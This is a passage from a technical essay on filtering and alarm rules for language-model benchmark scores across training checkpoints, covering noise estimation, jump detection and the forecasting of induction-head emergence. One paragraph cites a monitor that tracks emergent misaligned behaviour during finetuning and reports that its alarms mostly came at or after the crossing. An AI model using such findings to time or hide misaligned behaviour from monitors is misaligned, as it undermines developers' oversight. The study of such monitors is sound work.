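| 10 | 22.4 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 0.1 | −0.28 | 20.9 |
| 15 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 18.7 | −1.2 | −0.24 | 14.1 |

The acceleration-aware filter's level passes 18 points at the third checkpoint instead of the seventh, but the filter also smooths much less. The next table shows the difference in smoothing and includes the pair of filters at the higher noise ratio.

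| Filter | α | Noise left in the level (share of standard deviation) | Level passes 18 at checkpoint | Highest level | Highest three-checkpoint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity | 0.20 | 39% | 7 | 23.7 | 26.8 |
| Acceleration-aware | 0.44 | 62% | 3 | 24.6 | 38.2 |
| Constant-velocity | 0.50 | 64% | 3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Acceleration-aware | 0.71 | 81% | 2 | 23.3 | 58.7 |

The two middle rows give the fair comparison because their filters leave almost the same amount of noise. Both filters pass 18 points at the third checkpoint, but the acceleration-aware one overshoots more and makes the worse forecast. So almost all of its apparent speed came from weaker smoothing, which a developer can get by raising α in a constant-velocity filter.

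In a jump, the curve rises once and is flat again at the next checkpoint, so there is no sustained acceleration to track. The acceleration-aware filter still treats part of the first residual as a rising slope, and it takes several negative residuals to undo this. By then the estimated acceleration has become negative. With α = 0.71, the forecast peaks at 58.7 at the second checkpoint and falls to 7 at the seventh. Within those five checkpoints, the filter goes from predicting another large gain to predicting the loss of most of the real one.

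No choice of gains removes this swing. As with the constant-velocity filter, the errors after a jump must add up to zero. To follow steady acceleration without lasting lag, a linear filter with fixed weights must also have errors that add up to zero when each is multiplied by the number of checkpoints since the jump. A shortfall followed by an overshoot can meet the first condition but not both, so the estimate must cross the true level at least twice, with an undershoot after the overshoot.

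Simulations from radar tracking also give little reason to add an acceleration state. Blair (2023), in *Filter Design for Radar Tracking of Maneuvering Targets*, simulated a target that accelerates at 40 m/s² for 20 seconds and tuned filters with and without that state for it. Both types had essentially the same peak position errors, and essentially the same errors when the target wasn't manoeuvring, even though the acceleration state should have helped most during sustained acceleration. Blair warns that higher-order models add complexity and cost with little or no benefit, and sometimes make tracking worse.

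### Testing the residual

After a 20-point jump, the constant-velocity filter with α = 0.2 takes several checkpoints to catch up, because its level moves by only 4 points at the checkpoint where the jump arrives. But the residual at that checkpoint is the full 20 points, so the evidence of the jump is available immediately.

To judge whether a residual is unusual, we need to know its normal size. The residual's variance is R/(1 − α), so with evaluation noise of 2 points and α = 0.2, its standard deviation is 2/√0.8 = 2.24 points. A common rule raises an alarm when a residual is more than three standard deviations from zero, which is 6.7 points here. A 20-point jump produces a residual of about nine standard deviations, which noise would almost never hide.

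A 5-point jump is much harder to detect. Its first residual averages 5 points, or 2.24 standard deviations, and noise pushes it over the threshold only 22% of the time. Later residuals are no more likely to cross the threshold, because the filter has begun to follow the new level and their averages fall to 3.9, 2.9 and 2.1 points. Over the first four checkpoints, the test detects the jump about 35% of the time.

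Heavier smoothing helps this test. With lighter smoothing (α = 0.5), the prediction contains more noise, the residual's standard deviation is 2.83 points, and the threshold rises to 8.5 points. A developer could sensibly use a slow filter for the alarm and a faster one for the estimate.

### Adding up small surprises

The cumulative-sum test is designed for changes that are too small to stand out in one score. It keeps a running total of the residuals, measured in standard deviations, and subtracts a small allowance each time:

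new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + residual/standard deviation − allowance).

An alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold. The allowance makes the sum drift back to zero when the residuals are only noise. This version detects only gains, but a second sum with the signs reversed would detect losses.

For the 5-point jump with α = 0.2 and an allowance of 0.5, the noise-free calculation is:

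| Checkpoint | Residual (points) | Residual (standard deviations) | After allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.24 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.74 | 1.24 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 4.13 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 3.74 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm sounds at the fourth checkpoint. With a threshold of 5, it never sounds, because the filter's predictions catch up with the jump and the sum stops growing before it reaches 5. The model is still 5 points above its old trend. In practice, noise will push the sum up or down, so the outcome at either threshold is partly luck.

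One way around this is to stop updating the filter used for the test and compare new scores with its old trend. The 5-point difference then stays in every residual, and the test statistic passes even a threshold of 5 at the third checkpoint if residuals are measured against the evaluation noise alone. But a frozen trend gets less accurate with time. The filter's standard deviation for the slope is 0.15 points per checkpoint, so after ten checkpoints the slope error alone would typically put the trend off by about 1.5 points.

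The cumulative sum test works best on slope changes. Suppose the slope rises by 1 point per checkpoint and stays there. With α = 0.2, the residual never exceeds 3.2 points, or 1.4 standard deviations, so the three-standard-deviation test would usually miss the change. The cumulative sum passes 4 at the seventh checkpoint and 5 at the eighth.

But its alarm shows only that the scores have left the predicted trend, and the developer still has to work out what kind of change occurred and why. A steady acceleration of 0.1, for example, eventually gives a residual of 4.5 points at every checkpoint, about two standard deviations, which would also set off the alarm within a few checkpoints.

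### False alarms across many benchmarks

If the residuals are normally distributed and the filter's noise settings are right, a residual falls outside three standard deviations by chance 0.27% of the time. A developer who follows 50 benchmarks over 40 checkpoints tests 2,000 residuals, and should therefore expect 0.0027 × 2,000 = 5.4 false alarms. If the residuals are independent, the chance of having no false alarms is about 0.5%.

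To reduce the chance of any false alarm in the whole run to 5%, the developer would need a threshold of about 4.2 standard deviations, or 9.4 points in this example. A jump of that size would have only a 50% chance of setting off the alarm at its first checkpoint.

The cumulative-sum test has the same problem. A standard approximation for independent normal residuals gives one false alarm per 340 checkpoints at a threshold of 4 and one per 940 at a threshold of 5, which is about six and two false alarms, respectively, across the 2,000 residuals. The lower threshold catches the noise-free 5-point jump but also gives roughly four more false alarms.

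Different benchmark scores from the same checkpoint aren't independent. If the weights are in one of the transient bad states that Wang and colleagues describe, many scores can fall together. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster at the same checkpoints. Ten alarms at one checkpoint are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent alarms would be.

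### Raising the process noise after an alarm

After an alarm, the estimate still has to be corrected. The simplest way is to raise the process noise for a while, so that the filter gives more weight to new scores.

To track a jump, the developer has to add the extra process noise to the level. In Blair's constant-velocity model, all process noise enters through the slope, and raising that noise enough for a level gain of 0.9 would also produce a slope gain of 1.75. After a 20-point residual, the filter would then estimate a slope of 35 points per checkpoint. If the developer instead adds the variance directly to the level, a level gain of 0.9 moves the slope by less than 0.1.

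The table shows the error in the level when a developer does this at the alarm and then returns to the usual process noise. In the bad-score case, the capability never changed and one score was 20 points too high.

| Checkpoint | Real jump: no response | Real jump: noise raised | Bad score: no response | Bad score: noise raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 | +18.0 |
| 2 | −12.4 | −1.0 | +3.6 | +9.4 |
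| 3 | −9.3 | −0.6 | +3.1 | +6.3 |
| 4 | −6.6 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +4.6 |
| 5 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +2.3 | +3.4 |

Raising the noise removes most of the lag immediately if the jump was real, but it copies nearly all of the error into the estimate if the score was bad. After a bad score, the next one would be back at the old level and would probably set off a second alarm. Raising the noise again would immediately cut the error to about 1.7 points, but the developer would have recorded a jump and a collapse that never happened.

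Blair has two objections to raising the gains after detection. The response is late, because nothing changes until the alarm sounds. The return to normal is often late too, because a high-gain filter follows the target so closely that no persistent error indicates when the manoeuvre has ended. The late response matters for a 5-point jump that takes four checkpoints to detect, but matters little for a 20-point jump, which sets off the alarm immediately. The late return is less serious for checkpoints, because a jump is over at once and the developer can decide in advance how long the higher noise will last.

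Unlike radar operators, developers can also repeat a measurement by testing the saved checkpoint again. A second evaluation samples new answers from the model, so a lucky score probably won't repeat. If the weights were in an unusual state when the checkpoint was saved, retesting can't correct for that, and the developer needs to test a neighbouring checkpoint.

### Running several models in parallel

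The other response is to keep filters with different assumptions running at the same time and weight them by how well they predict the scores. The best-known version is the interacting multiple-model estimator. Blair's lecture describes one with a constant-velocity model, an accelerating model, and a fixed probability of switching between them. Before each measurement, the estimator mixes the two previous estimates according to the probabilities of the models and of a switch. Each filter then predicts the measurement and corrects its estimate. The model whose prediction fits the measurement better becomes more probable, and the final estimate is the average of the two filters' estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

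For checkpoint scores, a model that allows jumps in the level would be more useful than one that allows acceleration. In a simplified example with α = 0.2 and evaluation noise of 2 points, residuals have a variance of 5 under the ordinary model. The jump model, which has a 2% prior probability at each checkpoint, adds a level change with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the variance to 105.

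| Residual | Probability of a jump | Change in level, both models | Change in level, ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 7.5 | 49% | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 98% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | over 99% | 19.2 | 4.0 |

The filter smooths small residuals as usual but passes large ones almost entirely into the estimate, a nonlinear response that a fixed gain can't provide. It doesn't need a separate alarm threshold, but it still treats a 5-point jump as noise.

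A score inflated by 20 points would also look like a certain jump, because the ordinary model is the only alternative to the jump model. The developer can add a third model in which one score has unusually large evaluation noise. If that extra noise also has a standard deviation of 10 points, residuals have the same variance of 105 under the bad-score model as under the jump model. The newest score then doesn't change the relative probability the developer assigned to the two explanations. With equal priors, the estimate moves about 9.7 points, roughly halfway, and is wrong by about 10 points whichever explanation is true. The next score will be near either the new level or the old one, which shows almost conclusively which explanation is right. The estimate therefore lags a real jump by one checkpoint, and a bad score leaves it badly inflated for one checkpoint.

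Blair's 1992 report proposes an alternative for radar that needs less computation. A constant-velocity filter runs continuously, a second stage estimates acceleration from its residuals, and a soft switch gradually adds the acceleration correction as evidence for a manoeuvre grows. Across 200 simulated tracks, the method was clearly more accurate than an acceleration-aware filter while the target flew at constant velocity, and about as accurate during the manoeuvre. Blair estimates that running full filters in parallel would take about three times as much computation and track about equally well.

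The computation is easy with fifty benchmark scores, but choosing the extra settings is harder. These include how often jumps occur, how large they are and how often a score is badly wrong. A single training run may contain only one jump or none, so its scores may provide little evidence about the frequency or size of jumps.

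## Language-model checkpoints: measuring the noise and setting the filter

The examples so far used evaluation noise of 2 points and a value of Q chosen to give a convenient gain. With real checkpoints, a developer has to estimate both from data. Heineman and colleagues' *Signal and Noise* contains the largest set of relevant measurements. They asked which benchmarks can guide decisions about large models when developers can experiment only on small ones.

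### Noise in 30 benchmarks

The researchers tested 465 language models, with between 60 million and 32 billion parameters, on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Of these, 225 models cover nine sizes and 25 collections of training text. Twenty more, each with about 1 billion parameters, share one recipe, but ten differ in their random starting weights and ten in the order of their training data. The researchers tested the last 30 checkpoints for each of four sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models.

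They define noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its final checkpoints, divided by its mean score. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models in a group trained with similar compute, divided by the group's mean. The ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well (R² = 0.63) how often small models would rank two training datasets in the same order as large models. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor.

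To use their noise figures in a filter, we have to multiply them by the mean score. A relative noise of 0.05 at a mean score of 40% is 2 points, so R = 2² = 4. Dividing by the mean also makes a benchmark look noisier when scores are low. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, relative noise fell from 0.153 for the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.024 for the largest, partly because the largest model scored higher.

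Heineman and colleagues measured noise in the final checkpoints because testing them takes little compute. Across benchmarks, this noise correlated strongly with three alternative measures: the variation between starting weights (R² = 0.82), the variation between data orders (R² = 0.86), and the total variation over a whole run (R² = 0.95).

So the same benchmarks tend to be noisy on every measure, but the amount of noise can differ between measures. The amounts were similar in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). A 3-billion-parameter model's average score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between checkpoints, and three runs with different seeds scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning runs differing only in their random seed varied about twice as much as expected from sampling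 error on 1,000 questions. Variation between runs matters when comparing two training methods, but it shouldn't be included in R for a filter that follows one run.

Total variation is the average absolute change between neighbouring checkpoints minus the average net improvement. It gives far too low an estimate of R when a model is improving quickly, because nearly all the changes are positive and subtracting the improvement removes most of the noise as well. For the six scores in the first example (50, 54, 53, 57, 57, 61), the average absolute change is 2.6 points and the average improvement is 2.2, which leaves 0.4, although the typical error in those scores was 1.2 points. With 1 point of noise, the expected total variation is 1.1 points on a flat curve but only 0.1 on a curve that rises by 2 points per checkpoint.

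### What averaging improved

The researchers also tested whether the average score of the last five checkpoints predicts better than the final score alone. One test used scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from smaller models. Averaging each smaller model's scores reduced the prediction error on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points on GSM8K, but it rose from 7.7 to 8.9 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and hardly changed on ARC Challenge. These mixed results make sense because averaging can reduce random error in the inputs but can't correct a formula that has the wrong shape.

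Averaging raised the share of correct rankings of training datasets from 68.9% to 71.3% for the mean of all 30 benchmarks. An exponential moving average also improved predictions of which partly trained model would finish ahead.

So noise between checkpoints is large enough to affect decisions, and simple averaging removes some of it. These experiments don't test how averaging affects the estimate when scores jump, though. Lag causes little error near the end of training if scores have almost levelled off.

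A smaller study shows why the definition of signal matters. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Hindi model and tested it on ten benchmarks about every 10 billion tokens. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as a benchmark's mean score divided by its standard deviation across checkpoints. Unlike the ratio in *Signal and Noise*, this one counts improvement as noise. A benchmark that stays near 25% (random guessing) with a standard deviation of 0.5 points would get a ratio of 50, while one that rises steadily from 25% to 45% with no noise would get about 6.

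Fatimah and colleagues therefore also checked whether scores rose with training and how much they changed between neighbouring checkpoints. For most benchmarks the average absolute change was below 1 point, which implies noise with a standard deviation of at most about 0.9 points if the errors are independent and normal. They kept six of the ten benchmarks, including the Hindi version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, although they describe its curve as erratic and the model never scored as much as 5 points above chance on it.

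### Which errors belong in R

R should include only errors that change from one checkpoint to the next, because a constant error shifts the whole curve without changing its slope or jumps.

The choice of questions mostly produces a constant error across checkpoints. If a benchmark contains unusually hard questions, every checkpoint gets a lower score than it would on a typical set. The error can drift as the model learns to solve different questions, but it changes little between neighbouring checkpoints.

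Random sampling of answers adds a new error to every evaluation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this error by testing the same checkpoints with three random seeds and 32 answers per problem. The standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 problems from one mathematics competition and 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 problems from another.

Prompts, graders and other test settings also give a roughly constant error, as long as nobody changes them. In the same study, a stricter limit on answer length lowered the untrained model's score on the 83 problems from 66.0 to 57.3 and the trained model's from 76.5 to 69.2. If a developer introduced that limit halfway through a run, scores would seem to drop suddenly by 7 to 9 points. No value of R can properly account for this, so the developer should retest some old checkpoints under the new settings and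 measure the difference.

The last source of noise is fluctuation in the weights. When Wang and colleagues merged four neighbouring checkpoints, scores rose more consistently with training on 13 of 14 benchmarks. The rank correlation between score and training time rose from 0.24 to 0.75 on RACE, a reading test, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 on GSM8K. This suggests that weight fluctuation accounts for much of the noise on some benchmarks and little on others. But averaging over a moving window makes any curve smoother, so some of the increase in correlation would occur even if the merged models were no more representative.

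### Why the binomial formula can smooth too much

The usual error bar for a benchmark score comes from the binomial formula. For n questions and a score of p, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 625 questions at 50%, this is √(0.25/625) = 0.02, or 2 points. The formula treats the questions as a new random sample from a larger population, so it doesn't justify setting R = 4 when a developer uses the same 625 questions at every checkpoint.

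Miller separates the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the sampling of answers. In his example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 625 questions, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 1.2 points and the sampling of answers contributes 1.6. The total is 2 points, because the variances add. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gets a good fit to real results from a distribution with more questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Under that distribution, each part contributes 1.4 points, so R is 2 instead of 4 if it counts only answer sampling.

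If the evaluation compares the probabilities of fixed answer options, no answers are sampled, so the only noise comes from fluctuations in the weights. ARC Challenge is usually scored this way. Its test set has about 1,200 questions, so the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. If errors are independent and normal, the 1.7-point range mentioned earlier implies a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. Heineman and colleagues' figure for the smallest OLMo 2 model is higher, at about 1 point if its score was near 50%. With these standard deviations, the binomial value of R would be between 2 and 12 times too large.

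Sida Wang warns about the opposite mistake. A training curve on fixed questions doesn't show the error from the choice of questions, so a smooth curve can make the result seem to generalize better than it does. A developer can follow both recommendations by leaving question error out of R, running the filter, and then adding that error to the final uncertainty when making a claim about ability beyond the benchmark. For this last step, Miller notes that related questions provide less information than independent ones. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, accounting for this tripled the standard error.

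The question error in a comparison depends on how similar the models are. One of Wang's examples compares two models, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from answer sampling, because mostly the same tasks were hard for both models. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the models from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

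### Estimating R from repeats and from neighbours

A developer can start by testing one checkpoint several times with different random seeds, which measures answer sampling alone.

Results for individual questions give a much better estimate of the variance than a few total scores do. Wang's example has 100 questions, five runs, and a 50% chance of success on each question. An estimate calculated from the five total scores is typically off by about 70%, while one calculated separately for each question and then averaged is typically off by about 3%. The per-question method works because the model samples its answer to each question independently. It wouldn't work for weight fluctuation, which can affect many questions at once.

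Repeated tests also show how reliable a yes-or-no verdict is. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained small reinforcement-learning agents and retested their saved checkpoints with new random seeds. Evaluation noise explained only 16% of the variance between the final scores of one type of agent, but retesting changed the verdict on whether an agent had acquired the task for 8 of 30 runs. Developers looking for sudden gains should therefore be careful with any rule that depends on one score crossing a threshold.

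To include weight fluctuation, the developer has to compare neighbouring checkpoints after removing the trend. A simple way is to calculate, for each three consecutive scores,

d = first score − 2 × second score + third score.

A steady rise cancels out of d. If the errors are independent, the variance of d in the constant-velocity model is 6R + Q/2. With R = 4 and Q = 0.24, the variance is 24.12. Process noise contributes only 0.12 of that, so R is close to the average of d² divided by 6.

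For the six example scores, d is −5, 5, −4 and 4. The average square is 20.5, so R is 3.4 and the estimated noise is 1.8 points, while the typical error was actually 1.2. Six checkpoints are too few for a reliable estimate. With 50 checkpoints, the estimated standard deviation is typically about 14% off.

If checkpoint scores are independent and normal with no trend, a developer needs about 50 checkpoints to have a 95% chance of estimating the noise to within 20%. With 20 checkpoints, the chance is only 78%. Heineman and colleagues' suggestion that 20 are enough on most benchmarks is therefore too optimistic. They tested it by repeatedly picking 20 of the same 30 checkpoints and comparing the result with all 30, so the sample and the reference were mostly the same data.

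A jump also inflates this estimate. A 20-point jump makes one value of d about 20 too high and the next about 20 too low, which adds 2.8 to the estimate of R in a 50-checkpoint run. Dividing the median absolute value of d by 1.65 is safer, and gives the noise standard deviation if the errors are normal.

Comparing the two estimates shows how to reduce the noise. Suppose neighbouring checkpoints give R = 4 and repeated tests give a variance of 2.5. Weight fluctuation then accounts for the remaining 1.5, and extra answers cannot bring R below that.

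### Fitting Q on past runs

*Two novel costs for determining the tuning parameters of the Kalman Filter* (2011) describes Q as the most critical setting to tune. Q is also harder to measure than R, because the trend usually changes slowly. With evaluation noise of 2 points and α = 0.2, the implied slope changes are so small that the level takes about 17 checkpoints to drift 2 points from a straight line. A 50-checkpoint run contains only about three stretches of that length, so a developer should combine several past runs to estimate Q.

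One method is maximum likelihood. The developer runs the filter over past scores with a trial value of Q and calculates, at each checkpoint,

−½ × (ln D + residual²/D),

where D is the residual variance that the filter predicts. The best Q is the one with the highest total. Large residuals lower the total, but so does a large D, so the fit can't succeed just by assuming huge uncertainty.

The other method is to choose the settings that give the smallest prediction error. Barratt and Boyd (2019), in *Fitting a Kalman Smoother to Data*, do this by hiding some of the measurements, for example 20%, and adjusting the settings until the estimator predicts the hidden measurements well. Their estimator is a smoother, so it can use measurements from before and after each hidden one. To tune a filter, the developer should instead predict each score from earlier scores only.

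Because the estimates depend only on the ratio Q/R, prediction error can't determine Q and R separately. The developer also needs the measured R to know how large residuals normally are.

Both methods have a serious problem with jumps. If the past runs were smooth, the best Q for them will be small. The filter will then have a low gain and will need several checkpoints to catch up with the first large jump.

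Adding a run with a jump doesn't solve this. Suppose a run has 50 checkpoints and evaluation noise of 2 points, and α = 0.2 fits its smooth parts best. If the run also contains one 20-point jump, the expected likelihood is highest at α of about 0.7. That one jump would make the level estimate keep 78% of the noise's standard deviation at every checkpoint, instead of 39%.

A single Q can't describe both a slowly changing trend and a rare jump, so it is better to fit Q on the smooth stretches and handle jumps separately, with an alarm or a second model.

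### Checking the residuals

Once R and Q are set, the developer should test the filter on a run that wasn't used to fit them. *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes the standard check, which divides each squared residual by its predicted variance. The results should average about 1. With 50 residuals from a correct filter, the average will be between 0.65 and 1.43 about 95% of the time. If the average is too low, the filter's assumed variances are too large, and *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls such a filter underconfident.

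The residuals should also be uncorrelated. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves that correlated residuals indicate correlated process noise when the measurement noise is uncorrelated and independent of the process noise. This condition may fail for checkpoints. If a bad state of the weights lasts for several checkpoints, the measurement errors are correlated, and the residuals can't distinguish this from correlated process noise.

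For example, suppose the true evaluation noise is 1 point, but a developer uses the binomial formula and assumes it is 2. The developer correctly assumes that the slope changes have a standard deviation of 0.485 points per checkpoint.

| | Correct noise (1 point) | Assumed noise (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Level gain α | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Actual error in the level (standard deviation) | 0.79 | 0.87 |
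| Error that the filter reports | 0.79 | 1.41 |
| Actual size of residuals (standard deviation) | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Size that the filter predicts | 1.63 | 2.83 |
| Shortfall at the first checkpoint after a 20-point jump | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The wrong setting makes the level estimate only about 10% less accurate while the trend changes normally. It does more harm after a jump, and it affects the alarm most. A three-standard-deviation alarm goes off only at a residual of 8.5 points instead of 4.9, so it would usually miss a 6-point jump that the correct filter would usually detect.

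Both checks can find this mistake. The squared residuals average 0.38 times their predicted variance, far below the normal range for 50 checkpoints. Neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.31 because the filter adjusts too slowly, so consecutive errors tend to have the same sign. But with only ten checkpoints, an average of 0.38 would be within the normal range.

If the developer kept R = 4 and refitted Q by maximum likelihood, α would stay just under 0.5. Choosing Q to minimize prediction error would bring α back to 0.62, because that error depends only on the ratio of Q to R. The gains would then be right, but the filter would still predict residuals twice as large as they should be, and the alarm would be even less sensitive.

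Barratt and Boyd mention that engineers often set noise levels well above the real noise to make an estimator more robust. For jumps in checkpoint scores, this helps only if the developer raises Q, since a higher R makes the filter slower.

### Noise near the ends of the scale

Noise varies over a training run. Both the binomial formula and Wang's distribution give a variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. The table shows the answer-sampling noise for 625 questions under Wang's distribution. The last two columns use the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the ends of the scale.

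| Score | Noise in points | Noise in logits | Gain in points from a rise of 0.2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.06 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.07 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.2 |

If a developer measures R when the model scores 50% and still uses that value when it scores 90%, the assumed variance is almost three times too large. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) combines noise estimates from ten stages of training, which assumes that the variance stays about the same. Combining them gives a more stable estimate, but a filter that used a single average would respond too slowly near the top of the scale.

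The developer can instead recalculate R at every checkpoint. Using the predicted score to calculate R is safer than using the new one, because a lucky new score of 100% would imply zero noise and the filter would set its estimate to 100%.

Forecasts made on the logit scale can't pass 100%. In the earlier example of a jump from 70% to 90%, the constant-velocity filter soon forecast almost 110%. The same filter on the logit scale would forecast about 97%, which is still wrong but possible. The logit scale also helps when a benchmark's curve is S-shaped, because a steady rise in logits looks like a slowdown in percentage points once the score is high. It doesn't make the noise constant, since noise in logits grows as scores approach 0% or 100%.

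For a multiple-choice test with four options, the developer would first need to rescale the scores so that 25% becomes zero. Scores at or below chance then have no logit, so the method doesn't work early in training, when a new ability may be about to appear. Percentage points are more practical in that range.

### How many questions a jump requires

A developer can start with the smallest jump that matters and calculate how much evaluation noise is acceptable. With α = 0.2 and an alarm at three standard deviations, the alarm has an 80% chance of catching a jump at its first checkpoint if the jump is at least 4.3 times the evaluation noise. To have that chance of catching a 5-point jump, the noise must be at most 1.16 points.

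The table gives the number of answers each checkpoint needs, counting repeated answers to the same question separately. It uses the answer-sampling variance from Miller's example, 1/6 per answer.

| Jump to detect | No weight fluctuation | Weight fluctuation of 0.5 points | Weight fluctuation of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 | 320 | 380 |
| 5 points | 1,230 | 1,510 | 4,690 |
| 3 points | 3,420 | 7,010 | impossible |
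| 2 points | 7,690 | impossible | impossible |

When the weights fluctuate too much, no benchmark is large enough to detect a small jump at one checkpoint, so the developer has to wait for later checkpoints or save them more often. Heineman and colleagues compared benchmarks of different sizes and found the most noise between checkpoints in AutoBencher, which has about 30,000 machine-written questions. A set of only 300 questions from the easier part of ARC had less noise.

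Answering 1,200 questions once works about as well for the filter as answering 300 questions four times, but more questions are better for claims about ability beyond the benchmark. In Miller's example, answering each question four times instead of once halves the total variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are) to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the error from the choice of questions.

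*evalci* (2026) provides software that calculates how many questions are needed to detect a given difference between two models with 80% probability. For a 5-point difference between scores near 50%, the standard formula gives about 1,570 questions if the two results are independent. The software can also account for questions that are hard for both models, which matters for neighbouring checkpoints because they succeed and fail on many of the same questions.

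## Induction heads: an ability that appears abruptly during training

The 20-point jump in the filter examples was invented, but language models do make sudden gains during training. The best-studied example is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads as attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

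This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it. In a later layer, the induction head finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. In "Ada Lovelace", "Lovelace" carries the record "Ada", so when "Ada" appears again, the head finds "Lovelace" and copies it. A model with only one layer can't combine the two heads.

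Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also acquired most of their ability to predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. When a change to the architecture shifted the time at which induction heads formed, this improvement shifted too, and disabling the heads in small models removed much of it. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause most of the improvement is only correlational.

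### A signal that comes before the jump

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when this jump would happen in individual runs. The paper is a single-author preprint about small models, all trained on one graphics card. Howe trained 30 transformers (the standard design for language models), each with two layers, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The runs differed only in their random seed.

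A model's copy advantage is how much better it predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats. At an advantage of 2 nats, the model typically gives the right token about seven times as high a probability in the repeat. The ability counted as present once the advantage reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400 for the 30 models.

Howe also built 15 runs in which the ability could not form. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so the models had no reason to learn to copy. The other five used one-layer models. Measuring a false-alarm rate requires runs like these, where the ability never forms.

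| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of the jump | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early rise in copying behaviour | −0.03 | – |

The previous-token score measures how strongly a first-layer head attends to the token before the current one. It gave lead times of 825 to 1,125 steps. The loss rule ranked the runs equally well, but in at least one run its alarm came 25 steps after the jump, even though Howe had chosen the best loss threshold with hindsight.

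A rule that goes off during the jump will rank the runs almost perfectly, so a rank correlation can't show whether a rule forecasts the jump or only detects it. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, and reports this as a mistake. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives another example of detection without warning, using a monitor that predicts when a measure of misaligned behaviour will pass 6%. The monitor's false-positive rate was only 2%, but its median lead time was zero. Of its 24 alarms, 4 came early, 16 at the crossing and 4 late.

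The models' copying improved slightly before the jump, but this improvement gave no information about when the jump would come. Even if a filter on the copy score had tracked the early rise perfectly, its estimates would have provided no basis for predicting the jump's timing.

The precursor's benefit depends on what the developer already knows. A developer who had seen the other runs with identical settings could predict a jump between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a window of 1,750 steps. The precursor narrows this window to 300 steps, which is a real improvement, although the jump was not very hard to date without it.

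How often the developer tests the model also matters. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, one would fall within a 975-step warning period about 97% of the time, on average roughly 490 steps before the jump. One would fall within a 50-step warning period only 5% of the time.

### Blind tests and a trap

Howe then fixed the rule, including its forecast of a jump 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, before testing it on new runs. All 10 jumps fell within that window in a test with a wider model and less repetition in the data, and 9 of 10 did in a test with a new artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm, but each had only three blocked runs.

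The rule failed when the pace of training changed. When Howe halved the learning rate (the size of each weight update), the gap between the precursor and the jump became 2.27 times as long. If a typical gap of 975 steps grew to about 2,200, the original window would end more than 1,000 steps before the jump. Halving the batch size had a similar effect.

Across 80 runs, the alarm came fairly consistently at about 84% of the time to the jump. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a multiple, so that the jump should come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This window contained all five jumps in another blind test with a new learning rate, but it is much wider than before. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,480, which is almost as wide as the spread of all 30 original jumps.

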